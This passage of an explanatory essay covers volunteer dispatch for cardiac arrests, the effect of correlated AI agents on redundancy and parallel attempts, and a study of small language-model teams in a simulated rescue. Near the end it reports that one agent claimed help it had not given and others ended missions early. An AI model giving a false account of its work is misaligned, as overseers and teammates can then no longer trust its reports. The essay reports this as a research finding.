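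The simulation probably overstates how many lives volunteers save, because it assumes that everyone who accepts reaches the patient. Of the 5,208 volunteers who accepted in the records, 1,199 later dropped out and only 1,776 arrived. Some may have turned back because the ambulance was already there. Van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that such systems improve survival.

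### Whom to alert, and when to stop

The best number of alerts depends on how soon other help will arrive and how likely volunteers are to accept. Van den Berg, Fourmentraux and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to dispatch volunteers to out-of-hospital cardiac arrests*, searched for the rule that best balances survival against wasted journeys. They assumed that one extra survivor justifies 100 wasted journeys, because they know of no study that measures how much a wasted journey discourages a volunteer from accepting the next alert.

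These were the best fixed numbers of volunteers to alert in simulations of Auckland:

| Ambulance arrives after | If 14% accept | If 50% accept |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 9 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| 12 minutes | 4 | 2 |

They also proved that, in a simplified model, the best possible rule stops sending alerts once someone has accepted and never alerts people beyond a certain distance. It can stop because it always alerts the closest volunteers first, so anyone alerted later would arrive after the one who accepted. People beyond the distance limit would add little to the patient's chances and would probably arrive after the ambulance.

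A rule that also used each volunteer's distance did 1% to 4% better overall than alerting the best fixed number of volunteers. For example, if five volunteers are 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10 minutes away and the ambulance takes 12 minutes, the rule alerts three. When the ambulance took 12 minutes, the rule reduced surplus arrivals from 0.19 to 0.14 per patient and raised survival from 2.63% to 2.67%.

Stopping at the first acceptance is risky if volunteers who accept do not reliably arrive. In the Australian state of Victoria, the same app that New Zealand uses keeps alerting volunteers until three have accepted. This is deliberate redundancy: sending more helpers than the job needs in case some fail. A second volunteer is also useful because CPR is tiring and two people can take turns.

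### When every helper responds alike

The calculation with five volunteers assumes they decide independently. If they were five exact copies of an agent with the same information, either all would accept or none would. The average would still be 1.5 acceptances, but the chance of at least one would fall from 83% to 30%. If they decided identically half the time and independently the other half, the chance would be about 57%.

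A developer can avoid this problem in job acceptance by instructing every free agent to accept whatever the dispatcher assigns. Agents also do not get tired of alerts, so the main reason for alerting fewer volunteers does not apply to them. But the same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at a job, which help little if they all fail for the same reason.

Similarity between agents also changes the value of sending them in stages. Suppose each attempt at a hard bug has a 30% chance of success and, again, that half of the time copies succeed or fail together. If the first attempt fails, a second copy has only a 15% chance of success, compared with 30% for an independent attempt. The failure is therefore a reason to change something before the next attempt, such as the model, the instructions or the part of the code that the agent reads first, which isn't possible when five copies are sent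 at once.

An AI agent can confirm within seconds that it has started a job, so a dispatcher can offer the job to one agent at a time with hardly any delay. But finding out whether the agent has succeeded may take an hour, and five attempts in a row could then take five hours. If the job is urgent, it makes sense to start several different attempts together and stop the rest as soon as one passes its tests. Software can stop them almost instantly, provided that the agents work in separate copies of the project so that an abandoned attempt leaves nothing behind.

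New Zealand's records also suggest that a dispatcher should not assume that a volunteer who accepts will arrive. A volunteer who accepts and never arrives can stop others from coming, just as an agent that claims a task and then stalls can stop other agents from taking it on.

### Language models in a simulated rescue

Some research on language models in emergency services concerns the phone call. In *DispatchMAS* (2025), for example, agents play the caller and the dispatcher. De Carvalho Silva and Macharet (2025) ran an experiment closer to the rescue of the flood victims. In *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, they placed teams of agents in a simulated building with victims who needed water, food or medicine. Every agent knew the map and each victim's needs, and messaged all the others after every action.

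One study compared eight language models with a simple fixed rule. Under this rule, an agent ignores any victim whom a closer agent can fully help. It then chooses the remaining victim it can help most, or the nearest if there is a tie. Agents following the rule rescued 34 of 35 victims. The best model rescued an average of 28.5, and the worst 20.

The fixed rule needs no negotiation because every agent sees the same map and can work out for itself which teammate is closest. It is a version of nearest-vehicle dispatch without a dispatcher. It would not work for the drones on the pad, which are all equally far from the roof, or for agents with different information about where their teammates are.

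Some language model agents went to the wrong victim in a test where each of two agents carried exactly what one of the two victims needed. Others ended the mission early, and one reported help that it had not given. In a successful run, one agent often followed the other, and they were in the same room seven times, compared with once under the fixed rule. The best teams divided the victims explicitly, with one agent assigning the remaining victims to its partner.

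All eight models were small and open, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and each ran only once per set-up at each level of randomness. Leading models in 2026 would probably do much better. Some of the failures came from poor navigation rather than poor coordination.

The models did reach urgent victims in fewer steps than the fixed rule, which used urgency only to break ties. A designer could give urgency more weight in the rule, but would have to think of doing so beforehand, whereas the models took urgency into account once it was in their instructions.
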